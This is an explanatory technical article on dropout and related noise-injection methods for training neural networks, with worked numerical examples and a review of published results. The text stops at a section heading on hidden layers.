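# Dropout and continuous noise injection in neural network training

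## Overfitting and the idea of training with noise

Dropout is a method of training neural networks that switches off a random selection of the network's units at every step. Related methods keep every unit but multiply the units' outputs, or the connections between units, by random numbers, or add random numbers to them. All of these are forms of noise injection. People use them mostly to reduce overfitting, the tendency of a large network to fit its training examples closely but do badly on new ones. Engineers also use them to prepare networks for imprecise hardware, since a network trained with noise may keep working when its stored numbers drift.

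Training with noise is older than deep learning. *Navigating Noise* (Ferianc, Bohdal et al., 2023) credits Sietsma and Dow (1991) with showing the benefits of adding random noise to a network's inputs. An (1996) studied noise during training, including noise on the weights. Dropout arrived in 2012, when *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (Hinton, Srivastava et al.) reported that leaving out a random half of a network's feature detectors on each training case greatly reduced overfitting.

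### A small network

A neural network mostly multiplies and adds. For example, a small network might have two inputs, a hidden layer (a layer between input and output) of two units, and one output. Given the inputs 1 and 2, the first hidden unit multiplies them by its weights, 0.5 and 0.5, and adds the results to get 1.5. The second has weights 1 and −0.25 and gets 0.5. Each hidden unit then applies a fixed function to its sum, in this case the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The results, 1.5 and 0.5, are the hidden layer's activations. The output unit has weights 2 and 1, so the network outputs 2 × 1.5 + 1 × 0.5 = 3.5.

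Real units usually also add a constant, called the bias. A unit with weights w and bias b takes the activations y of the layer below, computes z = w·y + b, and outputs f(z), where f is the fixed function.

Suppose the right answer was 3, so the error is 0.5. The loss measures how wrong the network is, for instance as half the squared error, which here is ½ × 0.5² = 0.125. Training lowers the loss using the gradient, the list of rates at which the loss changes as each weight changes. For the output weight of 2, the rate is the error times the activation it multiplies, or 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75. The rate is positive, so this weight should come down. A gradient step subtracts from each weight its rate times a small step size (the learning rate). With a step size of 0.1, the two output weights go from 2 and 1 to 1.925 and 0.975, and the answer falls from 3.5 to 3.375 even if the hidden weights stay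 the same. Training repeats this over many examples, usually in small batches, until the loss stops falling or the programmer stops the run.

### Overfitting and weight decay

A model can easily reach a low loss on its training examples and still do poorly on new ones. Boston University's lecture notes *Generalization* illustrate this with polynomials fitted to points from a sine curve. As the degree of the polynomial rises, the error on the training points falls to zero, but the error on fresh points is lowest for a cubic. Above degree three, the extra flexibility fits accidents of the sample.

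Neural networks are far more flexible than a ninth-degree polynomial. In *Dropout*, Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues (2014) trained one with more than 65 million adjustable numbers on 60,000 images of handwritten digits. They point out that when data are limited, many of the complicated relationships such a network can learn exist in the training set only because of sampling noise, and will be absent from test data even if those data come from the same source. Performance on data not used in training is called generalisation, and techniques meant to improve it are called regularisation.

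The standard regulariser is L2 weight decay, which adds a charge for large weights to the loss. Instead of the loss L(w) alone, training minimises

L(w) + (λ/2)‖w‖²

where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights and λ sets how heavy the charge is. The derivative of the extra term is λw, so a gradient step with learning rate η becomes

w ← (1 − ηλ)w − η ∂L/∂w.

Every weight shrinks by a small fixed fraction at each step, and the data then push it wherever they push it.

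*Weight Decay*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, uses an example with two thermometers to show why small weights should help. The thermometers hang side by side, and a linear model takes both readings as inputs. Weights of (1, 1) and (501, −499) give the same output whenever the readings agree, but when the readings differ by a hundredth of a degree, the two models' outputs differ by 5. If the small disagreements between the thermometers line up with errors in the training labels, plain least squares will produce the large weights because they slightly reduce the training error. The sum of squared weights is 2 for the small pair and 500,002 for the large pair, so penalizing it with even a tiny λ rules out the large pair.

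The same chapter trains a linear model with 200 weights on 300 noisy examples. Without the penalty, the training loss falls to between 0.2 and 0.3, below the 0.5 that the true weights would give, so the model has fitted noise. Its loss on held-out data reaches a minimum of 0.8 to 1.0 after two or three passes through the data, then rises to between 1.1 and 1.8 in the four printed runs. With λ = 1/3, the held-out loss ends between 0.75 and 1.04, which is much better than the final loss without the penalty but only slightly better than the lowest loss reached without it. The practical benefit of the penalty is that it removes the need to find the best time to stop training.

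### Disturbing the network on purpose

Another way to eliminate the (501, −499) solution is to add an independent random error of about a tenth of a degree to each reading during training, while keeping the target unchanged. The modest model's output then varies by about 0.14. The output of the (501, −499) model varies by about 70, which greatly increases its training loss, so gradient descent moves away from it. The noise thus penalizes large opposed weights without an explicit penalty in the loss. Bishop proved in 1995 that training with noise on the inputs is equivalent to a penalty of this general family. Dive into Deep Learning's *Dropout* uses this result to introduce dropout as the same idea applied to the inner layers.

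Weight decay and dropout can work together. On handwritten digits, Srivastava and colleagues measured a test error of 1.62% for a network with weight decay alone and 1.25% for the same architecture with both.

The noise in noise injection is deliberate, unlike data errors from mislabelling or faulty sensors. In their standard form, all the methods below apply noise only during training. Each method is defined by what the noise disturbs, whether it is added or multiplied, and which distribution it is drawn from.

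Ferianc and colleagues list seven places to add noise, including the inputs, the target labels and the gradients. Dropout and its relatives mainly concern two others, activations and weights. Noise on a unit's activation changes the signal on all its outgoing connections by the same factor, while noise on individual weights gives each connection its own random number. The two are equivalent in the last layer of the small network above because each unit there connects to a single output, but they would differ if the network had ten outputs.

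Multiplicative noise scales with the activation it disturbs. If the random factor typically differs from 1 by 0.2, an activation of 1.5 changes by about 0.3, an activation of 0.5 changes by about 0.1, and an activation of zero doesn't change. Additive noise of the same typical size changes all three by about 0.2. Training can therefore weaken the effect of additive noise, for example by making the activations ten times larger and the weights after them ten times smaller. This leaves the network's noise-free output unchanged but makes the noise ten times smaller relative to the activations. The same rescaling doesn't weaken the effect of multiplicative noise, because that noise also becomes ten times larger.

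Describing the noise distribution requires a few statistical terms. The mean of a random number is its average over many draws. The variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and its square root, the standard deviation, measures the typical distance from the mean. A uniform distribution makes every value in some interval equally likely. The normal, or Gaussian, distribution is the bell curve, with about 68% of draws within one standard deviation of the mean and about 95% within two. A binary distribution has only two possible values.

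Designers usually choose the mean so that the noise does not push the disturbed number up or down on average. Borras et al. (2022), in *Walking Noise*, for example, draw additive noise with mean 0 and multiplicative noise with mean 1. Binary dropout can satisfy the same condition. Write p for the keep probability, the chance that a unit stays in place at a given step. The mask, the set of random factors for that step, then holds a 0 for each dropped unit and 1/p for each kept one, and the mean is p × 1/p = 1. The average of the squared factor is p × 1/p² = 1/p, and subtracting the squared mean leaves a variance of

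σ² = (1 − p)/p.

The variance of the dropout noise is (1 − p)/p, where p is the probability of keeping a unit. It is 1 when half the units are kept and 0.25 when four fifths are. This formula lets us compare binary dropout with Gaussian noise of the same variance. Dive into Deep Learning, like many software libraries, uses p for the drop rate, which is 1 − p here.

| Method | What the noise disturbs | How | Distribution | One possible draw in the small network |
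|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary dropout | Activations | Multiplies | 0 or 1/p, variance (1 − p)/p | With p = 0.5, 1.5 becomes 0 or 3 |
| Gaussian dropout | Activations | Multiplies | Normal, mean 1, variance σ² | 1.5 × 1.2 = 1.8 |
| Additive activation noise | Activations | Adds | Usually normal, mean 0 | 1.5 + 0.2 = 1.7 |
| DropConnect | Individual weights | Multiplies | Binary, dropped or kept | The weight 2 becomes 0 |
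| Weight noise | Individual weights | Adds or multiplies | Usually normal, mean 0 if added, 1 if multiplied | 2 + 0.1 = 2.1 |

The rows overlap somewhat. *Uncertainty Quantification With Noise Injection in Neural Networks* (2025) describes DropConnect as multiplicative binary noise on the weights, so it differs from binary dropout only in where the noise is applied. Some noise is partly additive and partly multiplicative. In *Incorruptible Neural Networks*, Jacobson, Feinberg and colleagues (2026) add normal noise to the weights but tie its size to the largest weight in the same filter (a group of weights that a network applies across an image). They do this to imitate analog chips, and as a result, rescaling the weights no longer reduces the noise's effect.

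### Narrow and wide valleys

Noise on the weights raises a question about the shape of the loss. Imagine a network with a single weight, and plot the loss as height above a line on which the weight moves left and right. Training ends near the bottom of a valley, where the slope is zero. The second derivative of the loss, its curvature, measures how quickly the slope changes as the weight moves away from the bottom. For a small move δ the loss rises by about

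½ × curvature × δ².

In a narrow valley with curvature 100, a move of 0.1 from the bottom raises the loss by 0.5. In a wide valley with curvature 1, the same move raises it by 0.005. If the move is random, with mean 0 and variance s², the average rise is half the curvature times s², so frequent small moves raise the loss far more in the narrow valley.

The loss of a real network has a second derivative for every pair of weights, and the matrix of these derivatives is called the Hessian. Near a trained solution, the loss can rise steeply in some directions and stay almost level in others. A solution around which the loss rises slowly is called a flat minimum.

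### Two outcomes that need not go together

Researchers measure generalisation by testing a trained network on new data with its weights fixed, and robustness to weight perturbation by changing the weights and recording how much accuracy remains. This robustness matters for analog chips, which store weights as the conductances of memory devices. Jacobson and colleagues explain that circuit noise, manufacturing variation and slow component drift all alter the stored values.

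Many researchers have hoped that flat minima generalise better, though the theory is disputed. The small network shows why flatness can't guarantee better generalisation. Suppose we multiply the incoming weights of its first hidden unit by 10 and divide that unit's outgoing weight by 10. The activation becomes 15 and the outgoing weight becomes 0.2, so their product is still 3. Because ReLU only cuts off negative numbers, the rescaled network gives the same output as the original for every input, and so generalises identically. But adding 0.1 to that outgoing weight changes the rescaled network's output by 1.5, compared with 0.15 in the original.

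Jacobson and colleagues found a gap even with noise that grows with the weights, which suggests that the gap is not an artefact of the fixed-size noise this trick depends on. They trained ResNet-18, a common image-recognition network, on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, with different amounts of weight noise. The networks trained without noise were the most accurate on held-out images when their weights were undisturbed, at 79.3%, but their accuracy fell to 47.1% at the strongest test noise, a setting of 0.07. Networks trained with noise of 0.08 scored only 77.1% undisturbed but 61.4% at the strongest test noise. At a mild test noise of 0.02, the networks trained without noise were still ahead, 77.2% to 76.2%, so the right amount of training noise depends on how much the finished network's weights will be disturbed.

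## How dropout works and what the first experiments found

Binary dropout changes only a few lines of the training loop. For every training example, the program draws a random number for each unit to decide whether to leave it out. Hinton and colleagues kept each hidden unit with probability 0.5 and, in their best runs on handwritten digits, each input pixel with probability 0.8. Srivastava and colleagues treated the keep probability p as a setting to tune for each layer, with typical values of 0.5 to 0.8 for hidden units.

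### One training step

With dropout, a training step on a small batch of examples goes like this:

1. For each example, draw a fresh mask r, whose entry for each unit is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise.
2. Run the example forward, multiplying each layer's activations y by the mask before the next layer receives them. A unit in the next layer computes z = w·(r ∗ y) + b and outputs f(z), where ∗ multiplies entry by entry.
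3. Compute the loss, and work out the gradients by going backward through the same thinned network, meaning the network that remains after the deletions.
4. Average the gradients over the batch and update the weights. Where an example's mask removed a unit, that example contributes zero to the gradients of the unit's weights.

For example, suppose a hidden layer of four units feeds a single output unit. On one training example the activations are 2, 1, 4 and 3, and the outgoing weights are 0.5, −1, 0.25 and 1. Without dropout the output would be 1 − 1 + 1 + 3 = 4. With p = 0.5, suppose the randomly drawn mask is (1, 0, 1, 0). This sets the second and fourth activations to zero, so the output is 1 + 1 = 2. If the right answer is 3, the error is −1. The gradient for each outgoing weight is the error times the masked activation, so the four gradients are −2, 0, −4 and 0. The weights leading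 into the second and fourth units get no gradient either, because those units had no influence on the output.

Suppose the batch holds a second example, with activations 1, 2, 4 and 2, the mask (0, 1, 1, 1) and a right answer of 2. The output is −2 + 1 + 2 = 1, the error is again −1, and the gradients are 0, −2, −4 and −2. Averaged over the two examples, the gradients are −1, −1, −4 and −1. A step size of 0.1 therefore moves the weights to 0.6, −0.9, 0.65 and 1.1. The third weight changes most, partly because it was active in both examples.

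### Making predictions

At test time the program deletes nothing, which creates a mismatch of scale. With its original weights, the full layer gives 4 on the first example. But each of the four terms is present in only half of the 16 possible masks, so the average output during training was 2. Srivastava and colleagues correct for this by multiplying each unit's outgoing weights by its keep probability:

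W_test = pW.

The halved weights are 0.25, −0.5, 0.125 and 0.5, and the output is 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.5 + 1.5 = 2, as required. The match is exact here because the output unit only adds its weighted inputs. In a deeper network with nonlinear units, scaling the weights only approximates the average of the thinned networks.

Most software now does the scaling during training instead. Each mask entry is 0 or 1/p, so with p = 0.5 the kept activations in the first example become 4 and 8, and the output is 0.5 × 4 + 0.25 × 8 = 4. The average output over all masks is also 4, the same as without dropout, so the trained network needs no correction. The table in the previous section uses this form of the mask.

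Srivastava and colleagues note that the two forms are equivalent if the programmer adjusts the learning rate and the initial weights. The weights in the second form should be p times those in the first, to cancel the division of the activations by p. The gradient with respect to these smaller weights is 1/p times as large, but each update must be p times as large. For plain gradient descent, the learning rate must therefore be p² times the original, or a quarter of it when p = 0.5. Someone who copies a learning rate from the 2014 experiments into modern software without this change will not reproduce the original training conditions.

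A similar correction applies to a network that has already had some training without dropout. Srivastava and colleagues scale its weights up by 1/p before continuing with dropout in the original form, which keeps the average input to each unit the same. They also found they needed a small learning rate, because at the rates that suit a randomly initialised network, the noise wiped out what the network had already learned.

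### Co-adaptation

Hinton and colleagues designed dropout to prevent co-adaptation, in which units become useful only alongside particular other units. Ordinary training can encourage this because the gradient for each weight is computed with the other weights held fixed at their current values. If one unit overshoots, adjusting a second unit to cancel the overshoot may be the quickest way to lower the loss. The pair then works on the training examples, but a new example may activate one unit without the other.

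In the two-thermometer example from the previous section, weights of 501 and −499 give an output of 2 when both readings are 1. If dropout deletes the second reading, the output jumps to 501. Weights of 1 and 1 also give 2, but the same deletion only lowers the output to 1. A solution that depends on exact cancellation has a very large loss whenever one of the cancelling inputs is missing, so gradient descent moves towards weights that work tolerably with many different subsets of units.

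The 2012 and 2014 papers both compare this with a theory about sexual reproduction. An asexual organism passes on its genes almost intact, including combinations that work well together. Sexual reproduction breaks up those combinations, which seems like a worse way to produce fit offspring, yet most advanced organisms reproduce sexually. One proposed explanation is that sex favours genes that work well with many different partners. Biologists call this mixability. *The power of randomization by sex in multilocus genetic evolution* credits the theory with helping to motivate a key advance behind the 2012 leap in deep learning.

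Srivastava and colleagues add an analogy, suggesting that ten conspiracies of five people each are probably a better way to create havoc than one conspiracy of fifty in which everyone must play their part correctly. As a made-up example, if each person plays their part correctly with probability 0.9, a group of five succeeds 59% of the time, so about six of the ten small plots should succeed. The plot of fifty succeeds about 0.5% of the time.

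These analogies explain why someone might try dropout, but they aren't evidence that it works for this reason. The direct evidence comes from what the units learn. Srivastava and colleagues trained two autoencoders, networks that learn to reproduce their own input, on handwritten digits. Each had a single hidden layer of 256 ReLU units, and one used dropout with p = 0.5 in that layer. The units trained with dropout seemed to detect edges, strokes and spots in different parts of the image, while individual units trained without it didn't seem to detect anything meaningful. Hinton and colleagues had seen a similar change in the first layer of a digit classifier.

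The pictures are suggestive but not conclusive, because judging a feature by eye doesn't measure how much one unit depends on another. The two autoencoders also had similar reconstruction errors on test images, so the cleaner features did not come with better generalisation in this experiment.

Dropout also made the activations sparser, so fewer units responded strongly to any one image. The average activation of the hidden units was about 2.0 without dropout and about 0.7 with it. Srivastava's master's thesis, *Improving Neural Networks with Dropout* (2013), covers much of the same work and gives about 0.5 for the dropout autoencoder. He left the weights unscaled for this measurement, so the test-time correction can't have produced the difference. A lower average is weak evidence of sparsity by itself, because dividing every activation by three would also lower it, and larger weights in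 the next layer could compensate. The distribution of activations is better evidence, with a sharp peak at zero in the dropout network and a large mass well away from zero in the other.

### An argument that dropout can cause co-adaptation

Theoretical work challenges the simple account of dropout. *Surprising properties of dropout in deep networks* (Helmbold and Long, 2016) studies a task with two training examples, in which the correct output is 0 when all the inputs are 0 and 1 when all the inputs are 1. A network can fit these data without negative weights, but dropout on the inputs makes their sum fluctuate, and negative weights can reduce the fluctuation.

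An example with two inputs shows how. With p = 0.5 and scaling during training, each input of 1 becomes either 0 or 2. A network that adds the inputs gets 2 half the time, 4 a quarter of the time and 0 a quarter of the time. Now suppose one hidden unit copies the first input and another computes the second input minus the first, with ReLU turning negative results into zero. If the first input is kept, the hidden units give 2 and 0, whether or not the second is kept. If only the second is kept, they give 0 and 2. Their total is 2 unless both inputs are dropped, and an outgoing weight of 0.5 turns that total into the right answer.

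The second hidden unit is useful here only as a complement to the first, so the two are arguably co-adapted. Dropout on the hidden units could remove one unit of the pair and leave the other, but a wide layer has room for many copies of the pair. Helmbold and Long prove that if the hidden layers are wide enough, every solution that minimises the average dropout loss on this task uses negative weights. Their proofs cover the cases of exactly two inputs and more than 18 inputs.

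They also trained 1,000 pairs of small networks on the five-input version, each pair starting from identical weights. The network with dropout ended with more negative weights than the one without in 584 pairs, fewer in 338, and the same number in 78. Helmbold and Long suggest one reason why dropout did not always lead to more negative weights. A unit that starts with negative weights may output zero on both examples, so its weights never change without dropout, but the noise from dropout can change them.

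Arora, Bartlett and colleagues (2020), in *Dropout: Explicit Forms and Capacity Control*, argue instead that dropout does prevent co-adaptation. By their measure, co-adaptation falls as the drop rate rises. The two sides measure different things, so both can be right. Dropout penalises dependence on any single unit, but it can also favour groups of weights that work together to cancel the noise it adds. It is therefore plausible, but not established, that dropout improves generalisation by breaking up co-adaptation. The benchmark results can't settle the question because they measure only error.

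### Results on handwritten digits

Error rates on the benchmarks of 2012 to 2014 have fallen a long way since, so the numbers below are mainly useful as comparisons. The experimenters usually made other changes when they added dropout, so it is hard to tell how much of each improvement came from dropout.

The most important of these other changes was max-norm regularisation, a cap on the length of the vector of weights coming into each hidden unit. If w is that vector, training must respect

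‖w‖ ≤ c.

Whenever an update breaks the limit, the program scales the whole vector down to length c. With c = 4, incoming weights of 3 and 4 have length 5, so the program multiplies both by 4/5 to get 2.4 and 3.2. Unlike weight decay, which constantly pulls on every weight, max-norm acts only when a unit reaches the limit. Hinton and colleagues liked it because it let them start with a very large learning rate without the weights growing out of control. Srivastava and colleagues suggest that the large steps, together with the noise from dropout, let training explore regions of the weights that would otherwise be hard to reach. They add that max-norm typically helps even without dropout.

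MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, has 10,000 test images. In 2012 the best published result for a standard network, without tricks such as adding distorted copies of the images, was 160 errors. Hinton and colleagues got about 130 errors with dropout on the hidden units and max-norm, and about 110 when they also dropped 20% of the pixels. The 160 was someone else's result, not a rerun of their own network without dropout.

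The 2014 paper reports a longer sequence, from 1.60% to 0.95%:

| Network | Test error |
|---|---|
| Earlier published network, 2 layers of 800 logistic units | 1.60% |
| Dropout, 3 layers of 1,024 logistic units | 1.35% |
| Dropout, 3 layers of 1,024 ReLU units | 1.25% |
| Dropout and max-norm, 3 layers of 1,024 ReLU units | 1.06% |
| Dropout and max-norm, 2 layers of 8,192 ReLU units | 0.95% |

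A logistic unit uses an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1. The step that introduced dropout removed 25 errors, but it also made the network deeper and wider. Switching to ReLU removed another 10, max-norm 19, and the larger layers 11. These last few differences are small, since with about 100 errors in total, chance alone would typically move the count by about 10 from one test set of this size to another. The contributions also overlap. Srivastava and colleagues report that a network as large as the last one is very hard to train well with standard regularisation, so some of the benefit of size depended on dropout.

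A fairer test used one architecture throughout, with hidden layers of 1,024, 1,024 and 2,048 ReLU units. Srivastava and colleagues tuned the settings of each regulariser on held-out validation images. Four of their results, including the two quoted in the previous section, form a neat comparison:

| | Without dropout | With dropout |
|---|---|---|
| L2 weight decay | 1.62% | 1.25% |
| Max-norm | 1.35% | 1.05% |

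Dropout lowers the error by 0.37 percentage points when added to weight decay and by 0.30 when added to max-norm. Replacing weight decay with max-norm lowers it by 0.27 points without dropout and by 0.20 with it. Dropout helped somewhat more than max-norm did, and each kept most of its benefit when combined with the other. Two other penalties added to weight decay helped much less, with errors of 1.60% and 1.55%. Srivastava's thesis, however, lists the 1.25% as dropout alone, without mentioning weight decay. If the thesis is right, the top row compares dropout with weight decay, and only the bottom row measures the effect of adding dropout to another method.

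Hinton and colleagues also tested dropout on pretrained networks, whose initial weights come from training on the images without their labels. They pretrained a deep Boltzmann machine, which models the images themselves, five times, and then trained it to classify digits with and without dropout. Standard training gave 103, 97, 94, 93 and 88 errors, while dropout gave 83, 79, 78, 78 and 77. The worst run with dropout beat the best run without it, so the difference is unlikely to have come from lucky starting weights, as it could have for the single figures in the tables above.

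### Results on other data

For photographs, Srivastava and colleagues used convolutional networks. The lower layers of these networks apply small filters across the image, and the upper layers are fully connected, meaning every unit receives input from every unit in the layer below. The Street View House Numbers set (SVHN) has about 600,000 training images of digits from house numbers. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which have 10 and 100 classes, each have 50,000 training images.

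| Data set | No dropout | Dropout in fully connected layers | Dropout in all layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 3.95% | 3.02% | 2.55% |
| CIFAR-10 | 15.60% | 14.32% | 12.61% |
| CIFAR-100 | 43.48% | 41.26% | 37.20% |

The extra gain from dropout in the convolutional layers was a surprise. These layers apply each filter across the whole image, so they have few weights and less capacity to overfit. Hinton and colleagues had written in 2012 that dropout was far less advantageous there. Srivastava and colleagues argued that dropout in the lower layers helps by feeding noisy inputs to the fully connected layers above, which do overfit. They dropped a smaller share of units in the lower layers, with keep probabilities falling from 0.9 at the input to 0.5 in the upper layers.

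Some of these improvements probably come partly from changes to the network. For SVHN, Srivastava's thesis reports the same 3.95% and 3.02%, but 2.78% rather than 2.55% for dropout in all layers. The thesis network had 64, 64 and 128 filters in its three convolutional layers and used max-norm only in the fully connected layers. The network that reached 2.55% had 96, 128 and 256 filters, different keep probabilities, and max-norm on all its weights, so the last 0.23 points of improvement may not come from dropout at all. On CIFAR-10, a published network without dropout had already reached 14.98% through an automated search for good settings, only 0.66 points worse than the result with dropout in the fully connected layers.

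The 2012 results on photographs have a similar problem. Hinton and colleagues report that dropout reduced the error from 16.6% to 15.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 48.6% to 42.4% on ImageNet, a much larger set with 1,000 classes. According to their appendices, however, the CIFAR-10 network without dropout had one layer fewer, and the ImageNet network without dropout lacked two fully connected layers of 4,096 units each. Hinton and colleagues left these layers out because they led to severe overfitting without dropout. The comparison is reasonable for judging how good a network one can build with and without dropout, but it doesn't isolate the effect of dropout on a given network. The 2012 ImageNet competition doesn't isolate that effect either. Convolutional networks with dropout won with a top-five error (the share of images whose right label is not among the network's five best guesses) of about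 16%, against about 26% for the best older methods, but most of that gap came from the difference between the two kinds of vision system.

Dropout also helped in speech recognition. On TIMIT, a set of recorded sentences, it reduced the rate of wrongly recognised speech sounds from 22.7% to 19.7% in a pretrained four-layer network. In a pretrained eight-layer network, it reduced the rate by only about one point, from 20.5% or 20.7% (the paper gives both figures) to 19.7%.

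The gain on text was smaller. When Srivastava and colleagues sorted Reuters news articles into 50 topics using counts of 2,000 common words, dropout reduced the error from 31.05% to 29.62%. That is a relative reduction of about 5%, compared with 14% on CIFAR-100 and 35% on SVHN. The researchers suggest that overfitting wasn't a serious problem with more than 200,000 training articles. The size of the training set can't be the whole explanation, because SVHN had about three times as many training examples and a much larger relative gain. The benefit seems to depend on how the amount of data compares with the size of the network and the difficulty of the task.

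A genetics task was at the other extreme, with only 2,932 training examples. The network had to predict how cells splice RNA, and was scored in bits, where higher is better. An ordinary neural network with early stopping scored 440, a dropout network 567, and a Bayesian neural network, which averages over many networks weighted by how well each fits the data, 623. Dropout closed about two thirds of the gap between the ordinary network and the Bayesian one, and was much faster to train and use than the Bayesian network.

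### What dropout costs

Srivastava and colleagues found that a dropout network typically takes two to three times as long to train as a standard network of the same architecture. For the ImageNet networks of 2012, training on a single graphics card took about four days with dropout and two without, although the dropout network was also larger. Training is slower mainly because the gradients are noisy, since each example trains a different thinned network rather than the full network used for prediction. Averaging over the masks mathematically would avoid this noise, but Srivastava and colleagues could do this exactly only for simple models such as linear regression.

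Many of the noisy gradients cancel one another, so progress at an ordinary learning rate is slow. Srivastava and colleagues recommend a rate 10 to 100 times the best one for a standard network, or higher momentum, or both. Momentum makes each step depend partly on the previous steps, which smooths out the noise. They found that momentum values of 0.95 to 0.99 worked better than the usual 0.9. Max-norm is useful here because such large steps can make the weights grow out of control.

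A dropout network also needs more units. If a layer of n units is best without dropout, one rule of thumb is to use at least n/p units with it, so that about n remain at each training step. With p = 0.5, a layer of 1,000 units becomes one of 2,000. If two neighbouring layers both double, the number of weights between them quadruples. The finished network stores and uses all of these weights, so it needs more memory and computation after training too.

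The keep probability p needs only rough tuning. In a digit network with three hidden layers of 2,048 units, Srivastava and colleagues found that the test error was nearly flat for p between 0.4 and 0.8. Below 0.4, both the test and training errors rose, which means that too few units remained to fit the data. At p = 0.1 the test error was about 2.7%. When they widened the layers to 2,560, 2,560 and 5,120 units, so that an average of 256, 256 and 512 survived, the test error fell to about 1.7%, which was still worse than with a moderate p.

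### When deletion cuts every path

In the layer of four units above, one of the 16 possible masks deletes all four units. The output is then zero whatever the input was, so the network can't learn anything from that example about how the input relates to the output. A deep network has many layers where this can happen, and a single empty layer cuts every path from input to output.

Devlin and Sanders (2025), in *Dropout Neural Network Training Viewed from a Percolation Perspective*, calculated how often it happens. Percolation is the branch of physics that asks whether a fluid can find a way through a porous material when many of its channels are blocked at random. In their model, L hidden layers have W units each, and every unit connects to every unit in the next layer. A layer loses all its units with probability (1 − p)^W, where p is again the keep probability (Devlin and Sanders write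 p for the drop rate). At least one path survives if no layer is empty, which has probability

(1 − (1 − p)^W)^L.

With p = 0.5, a path survives through ten layers of four units only 52% of the time, and through a hundred such layers only 0.16% of the time. Making the layers a little wider solves the problem. In a network of 1,024 hidden layers, a path almost never survives with five units per layer, but one survives about 37% of the time with ten units and 99.9% of the time with twenty. The critical width grows only as the logarithm of the depth. If the width grows faster than that, the chance of a surviving path approaches 1 as the network gets deeper, and if it grows more slowly, the chance approaches 0.

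DropConnect, which deletes individual weights, is safer in this respect. Two neighbouring layers have W² connections between them, and usually a few remain even when most are deleted. An unlucky pattern of deletions across several layers can also cause a break, which makes the exact probability harder to calculate. But Devlin and Sanders show that the critical width grows only as the square root of the logarithm of the depth.

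They then prove that a lack of paths can stop training altogether. Their proof covers networks without biases whose units output zero when their input is zero, as ReLU units do. In such a network, a mask that cuts every path makes all the gradients zero, so the weights stay where they are. The average distance that the weights travel from their starting point over the whole of training is at most

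M × (probability that a path survives) × (sum of all the step sizes),

where M is a constant. If the network is so deep and narrow that the probability shrinks faster than the sum of the steps grows, the weights hardly move. For DropConnect with layers of fixed width and a step size that shrinks in proportion to 1/t at step t, avoiding this requires a number of steps that grows doubly exponentially with depth, as an exponential of an exponential. Slower decay of the step size makes the requirement less extreme.

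If the network has biases, the gradients need not vanish when dropout cuts every path from input to output, because a bias can still change the output. But the output no longer depends on the input, so the update can reflect only the labels. Devlin and Sanders argue, but do not prove, that training should suffer in this case too.

They leave open whether any practical network is deep and narrow enough for this to matter. The digit networks of 2014 weren't, because even in a layer of 256 units, the size in the autoencoder described above, the chance of losing every unit at p = 0.5 is less than one in 10^77. The slow training that Srivastava and colleagues observed must therefore have had another cause.

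## Dropout as an average over many smaller networks

Averaging the predictions of several separately trained networks nearly always improves accuracy, because the networks make partly different mistakes and some of these cancel. But ten networks take about ten times as much computation to train and run as one. Srivastava and colleagues presented dropout as a way to get a similar benefit from a single network, with much less computation.

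If dropout can delete any of n units, there are 2^n possible masks, and each one leaves a different thinned network. Training on an example updates one of these networks slightly. Dropout can therefore be seen as training 2^n networks that share weights, and the scaled network used for predictions approximates their average. Each thinned network counts in proportion to the probability of its mask, which is p^k(1 − p)^(n−k) for a mask that keeps k units. With p = 0.5, all the networks count equally.

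*An empirical analysis of dropout in piecewise linear networks* (Warde-Farley, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2013) compares dropout with bagging, an older method that trains each model on its own random resample of the data and averages the predictions. In bagging, the models have separate weights and each is trained to completion. With dropout, almost none of the thinned networks ever gets a training step, because even a single layer of 256 units has about 10^77 possible masks. The untrained networks improve only because they share weights with the few that are trained.

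### When scaling the weights gives an exact average

The simplest case is a single logistic unit that outputs the probability of "yes". Its weighted sum z is the log-odds of yes, meaning that an output of O satisfies O/(1 − O) = e^z. Suppose the unit has two inputs, each of which adds 2 to the log-odds when it is present, and that p = 0.5. In the original form of dropout, which leaves the kept inputs unscaled during training, the four masks give:

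| Mask | Log-odds | Probability of yes | Probability of no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both inputs dropped | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Only the first kept | 2 | 0.881 | 0.119 |
| Only the second kept | 2 | 0.881 | 0.119 |
| Both kept | 4 | 0.982 | 0.018 |

The arithmetic mean of the four probabilities of yes is 0.811. The scaled unit doesn't compute this mean, because its weights are halved, so its log-odds are 1 + 1 = 2 and its output is 0.881.

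Instead, it computes a normalised geometric mean. The geometric mean of four numbers is the fourth root of their product, which is 0.786 for yes and 0.106 for no. These add up to 0.892, so we divide both by 0.892 to make them sum to 1, which gives 0.786/0.892 = 0.881 for yes.

Baldi and Sadowski (2013), in *Understanding Dropout*, prove that the match is exact for any single logistic unit. Let mask m have probability P_m and give log-odds z_m and output O_m. The geometric means for yes and no are

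G = ∏ O_m^(P_m) and G′ = ∏ (1 − O_m)^(P_m).

Dividing one by the other gives

G/G′ = ∏ (O_m/(1 − O_m))^(P_m) = ∏ e^(P_m z_m) = e^(z̄),

where z̄ is the average log-odds over all masks. It follows that G/(G + G′) = 1/(1 + e^(−z̄)), which is the output of a logistic unit whose log-odds are z̄. Since z is a weighted sum of the inputs, we can find its average by multiplying each weight by p, which is what weight scaling does.

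A softmax layer, which turns class scores into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials, has the same property. Taking the geometric mean averages the scores, and normalising corrects for the different sums. Baldi and Sadowski note that, apart from constant functions, only logistic functions have this property.

Hinton and colleagues point out that this kind of averaging comes with a guarantee. Unless the thinned networks all agree, their normalised geometric mean gives the right answer a higher log probability than they do on average. In the example, if the right answer is yes, the four log probabilities average −0.241, and the scaled unit's is −0.127. The difference of 0.114 is −ln 0.892, and it would be the same if the right answer were no. It measures how much the thinned networks disagree:

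average loss of the thinned networks = loss of their normalised geometric mean + disagreement.

The scaled unit is not guaranteed to do as well as the best thinned network or the arithmetic mean of the thinned networks' predictions. It gives "yes" a probability of 0.881, compared with 0.811 for the arithmetic mean, so it does better than the mean if the answer is yes and worse if it is no.

### Why hidden layers break the equality

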